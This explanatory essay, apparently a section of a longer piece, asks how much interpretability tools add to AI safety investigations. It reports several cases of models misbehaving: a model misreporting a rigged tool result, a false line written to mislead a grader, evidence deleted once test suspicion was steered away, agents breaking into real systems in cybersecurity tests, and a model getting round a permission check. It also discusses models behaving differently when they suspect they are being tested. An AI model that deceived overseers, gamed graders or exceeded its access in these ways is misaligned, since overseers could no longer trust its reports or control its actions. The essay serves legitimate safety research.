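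The cat-and-car neuron partly supports this defence. The neuron does respond to cat faces and the fronts of cars, as originally reported. Only the claim that these have nothing in common is in doubt, and one of the people who made it has publicly corrected it. Neural networks are also unusually easy to re-examine, because researchers can load exactly the same InceptionV1 and test a new idea on it, whereas a biologist may never see the same specimen twice.

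This is stronger as a defence of the science than of the tools' usefulness. The V-shape account took more than six years to appear, and in the meantime the field put a lot of work into tools for untangling neurons. An auditor who has to decide next week whether a company can release a model can't wait for a later correction. If the tool gives the auditor a wrong answer, it has done harm, even if researchers eventually learn from the mistake.

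Interventions offer more immediate protection. Even if researchers abandon transcoder features, the swap in the Dallas experiment will still have changed the answer to "Sacramento". The finding also doesn't depend on one choice of tool, since researchers find evidence for the same two-step route when they use individual neurons instead. In another language model, small groups of neurons link a city to its state, and changing their activity changes the answer.

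However, interventions are better evidence for claims about causes than for the labels researchers give neurons. Suppose researchers switch off the cat-and-car neuron and the network gets worse at recognising both cats and cars. That would show that the neuron matters, but not whether it detects two unrelated things or a V shape, since either would explain the result. To choose between the labels, the researchers need images that fit only one of them, such as a V-shaped flame, which contains neither a cat nor a car. IBTimes UK reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames.

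## What do case studies from real safety investigations add?

Developers also use interpretability tools on models they are about to release and models that have already done something alarming. They often publish the results in a system card, the report on testing that accompanies a new model. These investigators have less freedom to choose a behaviour that suits their tool, and they don't know the answer when they start. A decision, such as whether to release the model, may also depend on what they find.

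The drawback is that nobody knows the answer afterwards either. The organisers of an auditing game can tell a team that its explanation is wrong, but a wrong explanation in a system card may never come to light. Readers can still ask three things about each case:

1. Was the finding already visible in the transcript, the record of what the model read and wrote?
2. Did an intervention test the claim about causes?
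3. Did any decision change?

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 notices the tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a pre-release audit of the model's internals, which the company believed was the first of its kind on a leading model. The audit focused on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

The transcripts already showed that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested. In one test, a simulated user switched to the opposite political opinion whenever the model discussed the user's current one. The model objected that people don't change their minds like that, and said it thought the user was testing it. Remarks or refusals of this kind appeared in about 13% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated auditor, an AI system that acts out scenarios with the model.

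Two outside organisations noticed the same thing without looking inside the model. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an early version of the model mentioned being evaluated 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found unambiguous references to evaluation in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. But when the institute asked the model to distinguish tests from real use, it did about as well as earlier models. It seems to have become more likely to say it might be in a test without getting better at recognising one.

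Sonnet 4.5 scored much better on safety than earlier models, but some of that improvement might disappear outside the tests, because models that say they are being tested rarely go on to do anything harmful. Discarding every transcript in which the model mentions a test wouldn't help if it sometimes suspected one without saying so.

To check whether the model suspected it was being tested without saying so, the researchers trained an SAE on a partly trained version of the model and used it to compare an early version with the final one. For each set of prompts, they ranked features by how much their average activation had risen. On "honeypots", scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, the feature they labelled "fake or suspicious content" rose most. Features for machine-generated text, fictional content and discussions of AI safety also reached the top ten on at least one set of safety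 tests. For the honeypots, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about tests can't explain the rise.

On its own, this ranking is weak evidence. The top-ten lists also include features for word fragments, JavaScript code and colons in data files. The researchers picked the four features that fitted their concern and replaced the machine-written labels with their own. None of the four specifically represents being tested.

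A second comparison used the scores that each model gives to possible next words. The researchers exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor:

amplified score = score in 4.5 + α × (score in 4.5 − score in 4)

If a word scores 2 in Sonnet 4.5 and 1 in Sonnet 4, setting α to 1 raises its score to 3. The amplified model mentioned tests more often and earlier, including in a scenario where the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned one. This suggests that the ordinary model sometimes had a tendency to make the same remark even when it didn't make it.

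### What happened when researchers suppressed the suspicion

The researchers then tried to make the model treat the scenarios as real. They collected 14 patterns of activity that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features, and the other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Subtracting the activations for the second prompt from those for the first gives a pattern that should represent fiction. In each run, the researchers suppressed one pattern at every token. They set the strength of the suppression by trial and error, aiming for the largest visible effect that did not make the model incoherent.

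| Test | Model mentioned a test, normally | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, with one pattern suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the pattern |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 patterns made the model mention tests less often, but suppressing only some of them led to misaligned actions. In one scenario, the model played an assistant at a company that had been passing trade techniques to students, and could delete the evidence unseen. Normally it refused at length, without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed a pattern for "testing" as opposed to "conversation", it did its routine tasks and then deleted the evidence.

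Any strong disturbance might make a model behave badly, so the researchers also suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones. The model then mentioned tests somewhat less often but never took a misaligned action. This control is the best part of the evidence, but it doesn't fully cover the patterns from pairs of prompts, because their strength varied.

The chosen patterns might also represent something besides evaluation awareness. Anthropic considers whether some of them mix awareness with ethical behaviour, and thinks the features' meanings make this unlikely. But the "fake or suspicious content" feature also promotes the word "fraud", so suppressing it could make a model slower to recognise wrongdoing, which would matter in a scenario about falsified records. One transcript counts against this explanation, because the model evidently noticed a rule it was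 breaking while that feature was suppressed. It trained a classifier on user data marked "do not use" and wrote that doing so violated the policy. The prompt pairs are less open to the objection because they never mention good or bad conduct.

The 9% figure is the highest result from 14 patterns on one set of artificial scenarios, at a strength chosen to produce large effects, so it is not a reliable estimate of the model's true rate of misconduct. The true rate on realistic tasks could be much lower, or it could be higher if none of the patterns removed the suspicion completely.

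Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained only part of the improvement over earlier models. Even with the most effective pattern suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less on the honeypots than Sonnet 4 did normally (about 11%). On research sabotage, Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%. The researchers found no sign that the model was trying to fool its evaluators, though they say their experiments can't rule this out. In longer audits, most of the extra misconduct was the model going along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing its own goals.

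### Did the internal evidence matter?

The transcripts plainly showed that the model suspected it was being tested. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, also reached Anthropic's main conclusion from the model's behaviour. He pointed out that the model had improved in situations that could easily arise in ordinary use, which it could not have identified as tests. The interventions added an estimate of how the model might act if it did not suspect a test, including in cases where it had voiced no suspicion.

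Researchers can get part of that estimate by editing text. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research edited other models' written reasoning. Covert misconduct became more common when they removed remarks about testing and less common when they added them. This method doesn't require access to activations, but it can't remove test awareness that a model doesn't put in writing.

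The answer to the second question is therefore a fairly strong yes. A firmer test would use a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. Tim Hua, a researcher at the MATS training programme, and colleagues have trained models to act differently when they are being evaluated. If suppressing evaluation awareness in such a model brings out the known behaviour, researchers have more reason to trust the method on a model like Sonnet 4.5.

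It is harder to point to a decision that changed. Anthropic released the model. It called the model's awareness of being tested an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic, but the transcripts alone justified that conclusion. Transcripts also prompted a later decision. In a passage from the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card, reprinted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic withholds the full results of a suite of extreme scenarios because that model so often said it was being tested. The company assumed that the model also often recognized tests without saying so, and didn't trust the results.

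A test can be worth running even if it changes nothing, as long as it could have come out differently. This one could have, since on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 the same interventions raised misconduct on the honeypots above Sonnet 4's rate in some cases. If the final version had done the same, the claim that it was safer would have been much harder to defend. Developers could make such findings easier to evaluate by announcing in advance which result would delay a release.

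Claude Sonnet 5 still shows evaluation awareness. Anthropic's system card reports that the model mentions tests significantly more than earlier models did and that its internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use. The effects on behaviour have so far been modest.

### A tool result that Claude Opus 4.6 ignored

Several case studies from 2026 used Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into text. One came from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. A user gave the model a simple arithmetic problem and asked it to run code to get the answer. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

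According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 itself before using the tool, and then went back to that number. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

The transcript showed both the misreporting and a good clue to its cause. Since 491 is correct and the problem is easy, a reader might well guess that the model had done the sum itself, and could check by asking it the same question without a tool. The transcript doesn't show whether the model meant to deceive the user, which is what an auditor would most want to know.

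The researchers checked the explanation with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91, active since the original problem, outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 from the tool's output. The graph is useful support from a different method, but it only estimates causes and isn't an intervention. Editing the prompt to use a sum too hard for the model to do unaided could also test the explanation. If the explanation is right, the model should then report whatever number the tool returned.

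Neither check settles whether the model planned to deceive. That conclusion depends on the NLA not having mentioned deception earlier, and an NLA can miss things. Suppose there was such a plan, and the tool had an independent one in ten chance of mentioning it at each of the ten tokens before the answer. The probability that it would never come up is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so silence at those tokens would be only mild reassurance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present the case as an example of a workflow in which an NLA suggests a hypothesis and slower methods test it. They don't connect it with any decision about the model.

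In a more sinister-looking case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model was told to write a script without macros, but it used one and added a line at the top stating that it hadn't. The NLA's descriptions referred to a grader and to the line as a way of misleading it. None of this appeared in the model's written output, but anyone who compared the false line with the rest of the script would have suspected an attempt to mislead.

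The intervention relevant to this case used a different model and a toy problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number, and without the line it always gave an odd one. Those inputs and outputs alone show that the reward caused the behaviour. The researchers then took the NLA's description of the model's activity at the end of that line, changed "reward" to "penalty", converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This made odd answers more common than a random change did, which is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using, at least in the toy problem.

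### Measuring suspicion that a model doesn't voice

The NLA researchers also tried to measure how often Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. For each transcript, they took NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens from the model's responses, and counted the transcript as aware if an AI grader found a reference to testing in any of them. The Decoder reports that more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, while the share in which the model said it suspected a test was near zero on most.

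A threshold of 5% is low for a rule that needs only one hit in 50. If the grader wrongly flags one description in a thousand, the share of transcripts it flags by mistake is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

assuming the errors are independent. For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work (4%), though both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations.

Better evidence comes from changes that should affect the model's suspicion. When the researchers made scenarios more realistic, measured awareness fell, and when they steered the suspicion directly, the measure moved in the expected direction. This held even for transcripts in which the model voiced almost no awareness, so the NLA seems to detect something that searching the model's own remarks would miss. However, a capable reader might have guessed from the scenario that the model would be suspicious,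 and a comparison with such a reader would show how much the NLA added.

### What the builders of the tools say about system cards

Karvonen and colleagues find that most case studies in system cards lack that comparison. Their opinion carries particular weight because three of the four work at Anthropic and also helped write the NLA paper. They found no uplift from such tools in their CHIVE experiments, and asked what this meant for Anthropic's own reports.

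They write that without a transcript-only baseline, it is generally impossible to tell how much evidence the tools added. They suggest that future investigations state which findings came from the transcript and which came only from the tool. Some tool outputs may mostly confirm what the transcript already suggests, which can be useful, while others may point to something new.

They also point out that statements about a model's beliefs often imply a causal claim. According to one system card, a model regarded its way around a permission check as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it thought the workaround was illegitimate, and a description of its activations doesn't establish that. Investigators also often read the activations after the model has acted, and a representation of a past deception may differ from an intention to deceive. The same doubt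 applies to the references to deception at the moment Opus 4.6 answered 491.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore want readers to treat causal claims based on these tools as only "suggestive evidence". They would ideally like an intervention on the prompt or the activations to follow, but admit it is often hard to design one that changes only the suspected cause.

They also defend the tools substantially. Anyone can check the answers to CHIVE's questions by running the model again, whereas developers turn to interpretability when no such check exists. Investigators can also focus on tool outputs that are unusually specific or surprising, which may be more informative than the average case in CHIVE. Most importantly, the tools provide evidence about internal states that no other method can obtain. In their view, the negative result neither validates nor invalidates the use of these tools in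 system cards.

Developers could easily compare a tool's findings with explanations based on transcripts alone, even without knowing the true explanation for every incident. Suppose a developer has 20 puzzling incidents. A capable AI system reads each transcript and records its explanation before anyone uses the tool. If the tool's findings match that explanation in 14 cases and suggest a new one in six, and four of the six new explanations hold up when tested by intervention, readers know that the tool made a difference in four of the 20 cases.

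### Investigations after an incident

In 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during four cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's evaluation partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error meant they were online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the cases by searching transcripts. The widest search covered about 481 million transcripts; a simpler scan first flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed.

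The next problem was to work out what the models had believed. In one incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its intended target, tried eight times to abandon the exercise, and then broke into a stranger's machine. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model considered the possibility of an unrelated victim in only 1% of its blocks of written reasoning. When Anthropic questioned the model later, 79% of its answers described the machine as built for the exercise, and 21% described it as real but part of the exercise.

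All of this evidence comes from what the model wrote. It suggests that the model was reckless but didn't knowingly attack an outsider, and Anthropic was less concerned about this incident than about the other three. However, the model's answers afterwards may not reflect what it believed during the attack. Reading its activations from that time could help show what it believed.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the changes these incidents led to: better containment and monitoring, and new practices for outside evaluators. Most of those changes would be needed after a misconfigured test, whatever the model was thinking. Anthropic also gave METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, so people who did not build the tools or the model will examine the same events.

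### Two teams change course

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved towards practical problems of this kind, but they give case studies somewhat different roles.

On December 1, 2025, DeepMind's team announced that it had turned away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models. It would instead choose problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for those problems. The team's two main reasons were that models had become capable enough to make new questions testable and that earlier work had been disappointing. It had also found that its researchers' skills carried over to problems outside traditional interpretability.

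The Sonnet 4.5 investigation helped shape this approach, and in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda concludes that simple steering worked better there than complex methods. The system card is less decisive, because one of the two patterns it lists as most effective in longer audits was an SAE feature and the other came from a pair of sentences. But if the two work about equally well, the sentence pair is the better choice, since it doesn't need a second network.

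Under this approach, a case study can still supply a problem, a hypothesis or an explanation of one strange event, but researchers use the proxy task instead to judge whether a method is good. The risk is that they neglect questions with no obvious use. A commenter on DeepMind's post argued that important science often comes from open-ended curiosity, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical effects of their theories before inventing them.

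Anthropic's team announced its own change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly tried to explain fully how models work, and now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities now include detecting misaligned thinking that doesn't appear in a model's output and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey was also the lead author of the Haiku study, where he and his colleagues had argued for judging a method by its discoveries.

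One reason for the change is that transcripts may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The transcript-only baseline, which did well in CHIVE, could therefore weaken, and the same tool would then provide more uplift without having improved.

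Another reason individual case studies matter more at Anthropic than in DeepMind's approach is that incidents have created a growing need for forensic work, including clear public explanations of what went wrong. The team has put significant effort into investigating the cybersecurity incidents, and explaining a single event is now the purpose of the work rather than just a way to demonstrate a tool.

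Developers can also test the findings of a safety investigation in a way that nobody tested the Dallas example. If investigators blame bad training data for an unwanted behaviour, as they did when Opus 4.6 replied in the wrong language, the developer can remove the data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour stops.
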